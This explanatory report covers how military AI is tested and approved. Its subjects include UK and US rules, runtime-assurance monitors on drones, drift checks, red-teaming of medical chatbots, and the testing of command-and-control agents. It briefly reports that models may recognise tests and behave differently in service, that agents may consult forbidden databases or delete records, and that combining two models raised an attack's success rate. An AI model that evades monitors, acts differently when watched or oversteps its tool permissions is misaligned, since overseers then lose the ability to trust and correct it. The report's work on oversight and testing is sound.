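The main British guidance on this problem is the Military Aviation Authority's five-page notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (RN 2025/04, 2025). The regulator sees low-level requirements and their verification as the main difficulty, and warns that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. It says it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving these issues "without architectural mitigation". This means it has no set method for showing that a learned component is safe by itself, but it may be able to approve an aircraft whose design keeps the component's mistakes from becoming dangerous.

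The notice covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. A detector on a drone probably falls outside it if it only draws boxes on an operator's screen. If the drone automatically circles whatever the detector marks, the detector influences the flight path, so the notice covers it.

For a certified aircraft, the applicant must document a proposed approach and get the Military Aviation Authority to agree to it. The regulator recommends that early projects train the model on large, high-quality data sets, then freeze it and use it only within a defined operating domain. Safety-related software that keeps adapting in flight would bring "significant certification challenges".

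Uncrewed aircraft without full certification need safety evidence in proportion to the risk they pose to other people's lives. A two-kilogram drone over an empty range needs far less evidence than a heavy one over a town. If an aircraft in this category used adaptive software for a safety function, the regulator would expect a gap in the evidence, and the team might have to compensate with manual overrides, kill switches or limits on where the aircraft flies.

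The regulator also calls it infeasible to test an AI component in all foreseeable conditions, and says testing cannot replace sound development. This is stricter than paragraph 60 of JSP 936, which judges a system by its performance when nobody can explain its decisions. Both positions are defensible, because missing a vehicle in one picture does much less harm than a crash. But the notice is guidance, and a team that cannot comply because no suitable standard exists may still argue its case with trials, analysis and monitoring in service.

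### The monitor and the backup

The best-known form of architectural mitigation is runtime assurance. A diagram in the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems shows a machine-learned model, which performs well on average, running in parallel with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses between their outputs in real time.

Suppose an AI pilot steers a hovering drone towards the best view of a road, and a hill stands in the way. Collision avoidance could then work like this:

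1. Ten times a second, the AI proposes a speed and a direction.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would put the drone a tenth of a second later, and whether the drone could still stop short of the hill from there.
3. If it could, the drone follows the command.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor discards the command, and a simple backup program brakes and backs away.
5. The monitor returns control to the AI once the hill is at a comfortable distance, so that control doesn't flicker between the two.

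If the drone flies at speed *v*, its brakes take effect after a delay *t* and slow it at a rate *a*, and its position may be wrong by a distance *e*, the room it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 15 metres, *d* is 10 + 50 + 15, or 75 metres. At 30 metres a second, it is about 143 metres.

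The drone starts with enough room to stop, and the monitor accepts only commands that leave the drone enough room. The drone can therefore always stop in time, whatever the AI outputs. Engineers can check this argument without looking at the AI's learned parameters. They can also write the monitor and the backup as short conventional programs, to which the usual software standards apply.

The argument holds only if its assumptions are correct. If a heavier payload reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs nearly 77 metres to stop, even when its position estimate is exact, so it could hit the hill although the monitor worked as designed. The monitor also wouldn't prevent a collision with a new pylon that isn't on the map. Designers could add a learned obstacle detector to find pylons, but then the monitor would depend on machine learning.

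Monitors that flag unfamiliar scenes, such as snow, can't offer a similar proof, because they have error rates of their own.

Runtime assurance removes some tests but adds others. The guidebook tells testers to verify that the monitor detects problems in time, that control passes smoothly to the backup and back, and that the backup performs the mission adequately. They should also look for harmful interactions between the parts and check that the whole system works with the power and cooling available. If the backup is a person, like the safety pilots aboard the X-62A, testers must also consider attention, fatigue and response time.

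### What the approval leaves out

An authority that approves the hovering drone on this basis has approved the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the AI's choices. For example, an AI pilot that flew in circles would not trigger the monitor if it stayed well away from the road.

Frequent interventions by the backup can also make a mission less effective, even if it stays safe. Suppose the drone finds 90 per cent of vehicles when the AI steers and 40 per cent when the backup does. If the backup steers 30 per cent of the time in hilly country, and vehicles appear at a steady rate, the drone finds 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40, or 75 per cent of them. A test report should therefore state how often the backup takes over in each kind of terrain.

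The method fails when no safe fallback exists. A hovering drone can stop in mid-air, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, and a few metres above a runway it may be too late to land safely or climb away. Designers can sometimes make the monitor intervene earlier, while a safe option remains, but this rules out some of the manoeuvres that justified using the AI.

A monitor also fails when the system misidentifies a target. It can check whether a weapon is inside its permitted area, which takes only a position and a map, but it can't check whether an object is a rocket launcher or a bus. If a simple, provable program could do that, nobody would need the learned detector. Holding fire is a good fallback when the object may be a bus, but not when a missile is seconds away from hitting a ship.

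### One weakness, several approvals

A drone needs several approvals, and the same fault in its AI can matter to all of them. The Department of Defense sets out the connections in a table in its guidebook. This version has four of the eight columns and leaves out those for responsible AI, interoperability, and the verification, validation and accreditation of data and models:

| Machine-learning issue | Safety | Cybersecurity | Airworthiness | Directive 3000.09 (autonomous weapons) |
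|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Coverage, representativeness | Poisoning, data security | Coverage, representativeness | Unintended engagements |
| Human-machine teaming | How crews will use the system | – | How crews will use the system | Loss of control, unintended engagements |
| Brittleness | Predictability | – | Predictability | Unintended engagements |
| Robustness | Worst-case behaviour | Worst-case behaviour | Worst-case behaviour | Unintended engagements, loss of control |
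| Vulnerability to attack | Risk mitigation | Adversarial inputs | Risk mitigation | Loss of control |
| Development pipeline | – | Supply chain | – | – |

The table could save a team a lot of work. If the training pictures contain no snow, for example, the team could run one set of tests over snow for the safety, airworthiness and weapons reviews. But the table lists subjects to examine without setting thresholds, so the three authorities could reach different decisions from the same results.

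The blank under airworthiness in the last row is surprising because aviation authorities have traditionally looked closely at how developers produce software, which for a learned model means the development pipeline.

### Standards still in draft

Civil aviation bodies are trying to fill this gap. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The committee began with a gap analysis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes the purpose of this analysis as understanding "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for AI. The committee published that document in 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025).

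The main product, ED-324 or ARP6983, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reports that a seventh draft went out for open consultation. The August 2025 slides give a publication target of June 2026, while the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026. Neither body appears to have published the standard by early December.

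The title has changed from a "process standard" for products implementing AI to "guidelines" or "considerations" for machine learning. The narrower title suits the evidence better, since hand-written AI doesn't have the same problem. EUROCAE still describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", which overstates the difficulty for a frozen model, because such a model can give the same output every time it receives the same input. Engineers struggle because they can't predict its output for an input nobody has tried.

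In the meantime, the Military Aviation Authority points applicants to several other sources that they may consider but don't have to follow. These include guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency and a University of York method for building a safety case around a machine-learning component.

The European Defence Agency offers its white paper of May 2025 as "food for thought" for defence ministries and industry, so it isn't a standard either. Its contributors came from ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA. One of them, Fateh Kaakai of Thales, also co-chairs the civil committee, so the two efforts are unlikely to diverge much.

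The paper sets out a W-shaped development process. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with specification going down one side and testing going up the other. The W joins two Vs, one for the model on the developers' computer and one for the version on the aircraft's hardware. The paper also recommends a managed transition towards more runtime assurance, in line with the British notice. That seems sensible for flight control, but it would help little with a detector that confuses buses with launchers.

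### Directive 3000.09

Confusing a bus with a launcher is most dangerous when no person checks the result before the weapon fires. The American rules for such weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The reconnaissance drone isn't one as long as an analyst decides which of the detector's boxes to pass on to the artillery. It would become one if it carried a warhead and attacked whatever the detector marked.

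Such a weapon has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. As the Department of Defense summarises the requirements, reviewers must verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force
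- the weapon completes an attack within the time the commander intended, gets new orders or stops
- the design and the planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that aren't targets
- the team has plans for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action, that match the possible consequences of an unintended attack

At this stage the reviewers judge plans. Before fielding, a similar panel, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research, judges whether the testing was adequate and complete. The team must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Testers could easily measure this by introducing a fault and timing the repair, but the guidebook gives no maximum time.

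Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

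### The overdue update

An unnamed official called the January 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to an article on the website of the Department of Defense's Manufacturing Technology programme. The next revision could go further. On 5 June 2026 the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by 3 September, but the department doesn't appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

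A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could weaken the safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident to make the host country close its bases to American forces. This is a good argument for testing against attack, because the enemy would gain more from the incident than from destroying the weapon. But the 90-day deadline applies to the policy, not the tests, so the effect on testing depends on what the new policy requires.

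In the memorandum, the White House orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also demands AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is closer to the British meaning than to the older American ones. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which they will publish only "where appropriate".

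Congress may settle part of the approval question itself. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a Senate bill. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

Critics also disagree about what the directive should cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. That would matter for the reconnaissance drone, which needs no senior review. If its analyst accepts 60 per cent of wrong boxes, the software in effect chooses many of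 the targets. Reviewing every program that influences targeting could overwhelm three senior officials, so a narrower rule might cover only software whose wrong recommendations operators accept more often than a set limit.

### Legal reviews and test data

New weapons need a legal review whether or not they are autonomous. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States and India are not, but American policy also requires a legal review.

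One of the lawyers' questions is whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target. For a learned detector, the answer depends on test results and on where the weapon will be used. Suppose an autonomous drone attacks every vehicle its detector marks, finds 90 per cent of rocket launchers and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilian vehicles:

| Area | Launchers | Civilian vehicles | Expected attacks on launchers | Expected attacks on civilian vehicles |
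|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Edge of a town | 5 | 200 | 4.5 | 4 |

About 2 per cent of the attacks would hit civilian vehicles in the desert, compared with 47 per cent near the town. The law sets no maximum error rate, but a lawyer could reasonably approve the drone for the desert and forbid it near the town. For each setting, the lawyer needs the false-alarm rate and the number of trials used to measure it.

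Engineers can build part of that legal decision into the drone. A runtime monitor can compare the drone's position with a map and block any attack outside the approved area. It can't detect civilian traffic inside that area, such as a convoy of buses that drove into the desert that morning, so someone still has to check for it before launch.

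## Software updates, language models and agents

An approval is based on tests of one version of a system. If the manufacturer retrains a drone's detector a month later, the test results apply to software that no unit still uses. A language model can change whenever its supplier updates it, and a software agent with memory can change its behaviour without an update.

### Testing an update

Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 requires British teams that update an AI component to test its existing behaviour as well as its new behaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests on the new version. One danger is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. For instance, a detector retrained on pictures of snow might find fewer vehicles in scrub.

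A total score can hide such a loss. Two versions of the detector might produce these results on the same 1,000 vehicles:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 840 | 60 |
| Old version missed it | 70 | 30 |

The new version finds 910 vehicles and the old one 900. It finds 70 that the old version missed and misses 60 that the old version found. If the update made no real difference, and each of these 130 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, gains would lead by at least 10 about a fifth of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of an improvement. The 60 losses could also matter more than the higher total, for example if 40 of them are rocket launchers. The team should therefore set a maximum number of losses for each type of vehicle and each condition before it runs the test.

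If each monthly update is compared only with the previous version and may be up to 1 percentage point worse, the detector can lose 12 points in a year without failing a test. Comparing every update with the version the authority originally approved prevents this.

Repeatedly tuning a weapon for one region carries a related risk. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the weapon can then perform worse in other environments, including some that were in its training data but where nobody has field-tested it.

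British teams must also show that a model still performs after a substantive change to the computer that runs it, such as a new processor or operating system. An easy first check is to run the same 10,000 pictures on both computers and examine every picture where the model's boxes differ. If the AI moves to a drone with a different camera, the team must analyse and mitigate the differences. Before anyone retrains or reuses a model, the risk owner must have enough information about its known weaknesses and operating domain to understand the risk.

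### Noticing drift without the right answers

Drift is a loss of performance after fielding caused by changes in the world, the data or the model. It is hard to notice because nobody labels the pictures from ordinary missions, so the unit can't recalculate recall every week.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to monitor two things: whether the system is still inside its operating domain, and whether its performance is still acceptable. The first doesn't need labels. If 50 per cent of the training pictures show pasture, 30 per cent scrub and 20 per cent woodland, but last month's flights were 20, 30 and 50 per cent, the mix has clearly moved. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the old and new shares of each terrain and *m* is their average, it is

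½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Here it is about 0.1. That is a reason for the team to check its test results for woodland, or to get some if it has none, but it doesn't show whether the detector works worse there.

Checking performance is harder. If the number of boxes per hour falls by half, the enemy may have left or the detector may be missing half the vehicles. The operators' decisions are more informative, provided the team has tested the operators. If they accept 95 per cent of correct boxes and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and *A* is the share of all boxes they accept, then

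precision = (*A* − 0.60) ÷ 0.35

An acceptance rate of 91.5 per cent implies a precision of 90 per cent. If acceptance falls to 84.5 per cent, precision has fallen to 70 per cent. A monitor set to detect only large changes in acceptance would miss this. The estimate is unreliable if the operators have become more or less careful, and it excludes vehicles that never got a box.

To measure those, the unit can fly the drone past its own vehicles, parked at recorded positions. Suppose the drone passes ten a week and normally finds 90 per cent of them. If the unit raises an alarm whenever the drone finds six or fewer, a false alarm will occur about once in 78 weeks. If recall drops to 70 per cent, the alarm will take about three weeks on average. With ten vehicles a month, it would take about three months, and the drone would keep missing targets in the meantime. The ministry could use a calculation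 like this to turn its "appropriate rate" of monitoring into a schedule. Friendly vehicles may be easier to detect than enemy ones, though, so the check is better for noticing a change in recall than for estimating recall in combat.

For important or risky decisions, the ministry also wants a subject expert to check the AI's output. The expert could catch errors that automatic monitors miss, but one who sees only the boxes will not notice if any are missing.

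### What counts as a substantial change

American programme managers set their own criteria for new tests after fielding. Directive 3000.09 calls for review of autonomous weapons after model updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise it for not defining a "substantial" update or setting how often to re-evaluate models that developers retrain or that keep learning. They report that critics inside and outside the defence industry therefore fear some weapons will enter service without rigorous review.

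Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the British guidance of 2024 a stronger foundation, although they note that it also doesn't specify how to validate adaptive models. The British rule on updates is stricter because paragraph 172 applies to every update of the AI, however small. This is useful because nobody has to decide first whether the change is substantial. However, it requires more testing, and the ministry hasn't said how much is enough.

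If an authority does want a threshold, one based on the software's behaviour would work better than one based on the size of the change. Retraining can alter millions of parameters slightly without moving a single box, while changing one number, the display threshold, could double the false alarms. An update might count as substantial if it changes more than 1 per cent of the boxes on a fixed set of pictures, lowers recall by more than 2 points for any type of vehicle, or comes with a new use for the drone. Software could make the first two checks overnight, and only substantial updates would need new flights.

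Developers would have to measure each update's changes against the approved version. Otherwise, they could divide a large update into ten small ones. A fixed test set also can't show how an update changes the system's behaviour in conditions the set doesn't include, so some updates chosen at random should get new test flights anyway.

### Language models on military networks

General-purpose language models have reached military users quickly. The Department of War describes GenAI.mil as a portal that gives all its personnel access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports an expansion of the portal announced on 31 August. The American Bazaar reports agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*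 (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury.

The only check officials routinely mention is a security level. GenAI.mil runs at "Impact Level 5" and above, a standard for cloud services that handle sensitive data. The standard covers things such as where the data is stored and who can access it, so a model that meets it can still give wrong answers. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any accuracy tests it ran before allowing these models on its networks.

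Guidance on testing language models is also thin. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing leaves out generative AI, though CDAO has been working on a toolkit for it. The verification paragraphs of JSP 936 include no special method for free text.

The Pentagon's best-documented test of language models concerned medicine. CDAO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts red-team three models, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad answers. They tested the models on summarising clinical notes and on giving medical advice as a chatbot. The results, announced by CDAO in January 2025, included more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. CDAO planned to use these findings to build benchmarks for future products.

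Medical staff are good testers for this job because they can recognise advice that sounds right but isn't. Developers can use the 800 findings to decide what to fix, but a hospital commander can't use them to estimate how often the chatbot will mislead a patient. That rate depends on the number of conversations, and 800 findings from 1,600 conversations would mean something different from 800 findings from 16,000. The participants were also trying to find faults, so their questions were not typical of a clinic's.

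### Why free text has no simple error rate

A vehicle detector either finds a tank or misses it, but a written answer can be partly right, so its error rate depends on what testers count. Suppose 100 summaries contain ten statements each, and 50 of the 1,000 statements are wrong. The error rate is 5 per cent if testers count statements. If they count summaries that contain an error, it could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if all the errors are in five summaries, to 50 per cent, if 50 summaries have one error each.

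Omissions are harder to test for, because testers must first agree on what a good summary should include. Errors also differ in importance. A wrong date in a patient's history may be harmless, but a missing allergy could be fatal. Two doctors may disagree about cases in between.

Answers also vary with the wording of the question, and often from one run to the next. If a dangerous answer appears in 5 per cent of runs, a tester who asks the question 20 times has only about a 64 per cent chance of seeing it. Recent models often identify their situation as a possible test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so they may behave differently in service than in a trial.

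Testers can get more reliable numbers by narrowing the task. If a language model turns the drone's detection boxes into a written report, they can separately count the vehicles in the report that match no box, the boxes the report leaves out, and the map references the model copied wrongly. Each count has a right answer and a known total, so testers can calculate an error rate. They can't score the report's assessment of what the enemy intends this way, so experts have to judge it case by case.

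### Agent Network

An agent is a language model with tools, and often a memory, that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that the Pentagon began introducing Google's Gemini agents for routine work on unclassified networks in March 2026 and planned to extend them to classified networks later.

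On 25 June the Department of War launched a more consequential project, Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The contractors are Palantir, which supplies Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents. Officials say Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and they promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

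The announcement names no test method, measure or pass mark, and no results appear to have become public since. In November, *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reported new funding for one of the contractors, which is evidence of investors' confidence but not of the agents' accuracy. The department may have tested Agent Network in secret. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that each project of this kind has one accountable leader and reports monthly to the Deputy Secretary, who could ask for test results each time. The promise counts as "stated only" until the department publishes a method.

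In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official not directly affiliated with the programme described tracking every agent's performance as a major challenge. The same article cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that language models must fail on some tasks because they can do only a limited amount of computation per word. That limit is real for a single step, but an agent can take more steps or hand a calculation to an ordinary program. The limit is therefore a reason to test agents on hard tasks, but it doesn't prove that they will fail.

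### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

The fullest analysis of how to test military AI agents is *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026). They extracted 240 test practices from public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They conclude that established methods rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

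| What testers normally assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force without protection before an attack |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | Somebody adds a tool or another agent after approval |
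| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small difference in the first step changes all the later ones |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows, and its behaviour changes with it |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts say something about the whole | One agent's free text becomes the next agent's input |
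| An operator can step in | Decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them |

Long tasks are a problem because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. As a rough estimate, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task correctly about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), if any mistake spoils the result. Real agents may notice and repair a mistake, or may build on it, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Testers have to run the whole task because they can't work out this rate from tests of single steps.

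An agent that keeps a map of enemy positions in memory passes on its own guesses along with the observations, and the officer on the next shift may not be able to tell them apart. Staff could return the agent to its tested state by erasing its memory, but the memory is much of the reason for using the agent. Normal version control doesn't help, because the memory changes while the software stays the same.

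A change in an agent's priorities is equally hard to judge from outside. An agent that moves drones from the north to the south may be responding to new intelligence or may have misunderstood the commander's intent, and the order looks the same in both cases.

Combining agents adds failures that none of them has alone. One agent might propose a sound strike and another a workable supply plan, but the two plans might assume that the same trucks are in different places. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. The experiment did not test a military system, but its result is a good reason to attack the combined system during testing.

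Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, without running their own trials. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solutions. Their argument is still persuasive for memory and changing connections, because these alter the tested system by design. Experiments are needed to establish how much the alterations matter in practice.

### Narrower claims

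Current methods therefore cannot support a claim as broad as "Agent Network is reliable". Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims if several immature methods improve.

A team might limit its claims about an agent to a defined role. For example, it might claim only that the agent can list possible drone routes for a brigade in a given area, and then test a sample of situations from that role. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar with road types and weather. An enemy's possible actions are harder to list than weather conditions, so the tests would cover them less completely.

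Testers can grade the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent may recommend the right route after consulting a forbidden database or deleting a record, which a check of the answer alone would miss. Reading every log is slow, so testers may have another language model grade the logs. But in the first benchmark of such graders with expert labels, none did well on every type of task, and rewording the instructions can change their verdicts. Richard and colleagues consider them better suited to finding suspicious runs than to certifying an agent.

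Some rules can be enforced without a grader. A small program can sit between the agent and its tools and block any message to the artillery that lacks a named officer's approval. Like the runtime monitors on aircraft, this program can enforce only rules that someone can write down precisely, so it can check whether the officer approved the message but not whether the officer was right to approve it.

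The team also needs to know how much the agent's answers vary when nothing has changed. Testers can run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. If the agent recommends the northern route in 24 of 30 runs, one southern recommendation the next week would not by itself be a sign of drift, but 16 southern recommendations in 30 runs would be.

To separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as approved and periodically giving it and the fielded agent the same questions. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 12 per cent of questions, while the copy and the fielded agent disagree on 18 per cent. Chance could easily produce that gap with 100 questions but is very unlikely to with 1,000, in which case staff should investigate what the agent has learned. They can do this by replaying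 a run with the recorded tool responses and changing one item of memory at a time.

The team may then have to correct the agent, which is harder than deleting one entry. If a false report of a rocket launcher has already reached a summary, a second agent and a list of possible strikes, the team has to remove every copy. Testers could plant a false report, retract it and count the items still based on it. Even if 36 of 40 affected items are correct after ten minutes, the other four could include a proposed strike on a farm.

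Richard and colleagues do not assess whether operators can supervise agents effectively, because that requires trials with people and a stable baseline. Yet the Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If the agents consider hundreds of options and show commanders three, a trial would need to count how often the agents left out the best option and how often commanders noticed.

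### When evidence expires

Since an agent can change without an update, Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should carry defined expiry conditions, with a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The decision to field the agent then becomes one that officials keep renewing. For a route-planning agent, the evidence might expire when:

- someone connects a new tool, data source or agent
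- the supplier changes the underlying model
- disagreement with the frozen copy exceeds a set limit
- the brigade moves to a kind of terrain or enemy that the tests did not include

Conditions like these are more sensible than a fixed date, because an agent might change greatly in a week or hardly at all in a year. But they work only if somebody is watching for them, and people may miss a slow change. A fixed date is cruder but much easier to audit. A ministry could use both, so that the evidence lapses after six months even if no condition has been met.

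Useful agents could also become impractical if their approvals expire often. Richard and colleagues point to American medical device regulators, who can approve a plan for certain changes in advance. Similarly, an authority could let a team add weather data to the planning agent after an automatic regression test, but require a new review before the agent handles targets.

Nobody has established how much an agent's behaviour must change before the agent should be retested, returned to an earlier version or withdrawn. Richard and colleagues count this among the main unsolved problems. A strict limit would interrupt operations over harmless variation, while a loose one would let a faulty agent continue. Trials could help to set the limit by introducing known faults and measuring how much the agent's behaviour changes before its plans become unsafe.

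The approval should also state what happens if the evidence expires during a battle. Staff might switch to the frozen copy, or plan routes by hand until testers have checked the agent. Planning by hand takes longer and works only if staff still practise it.
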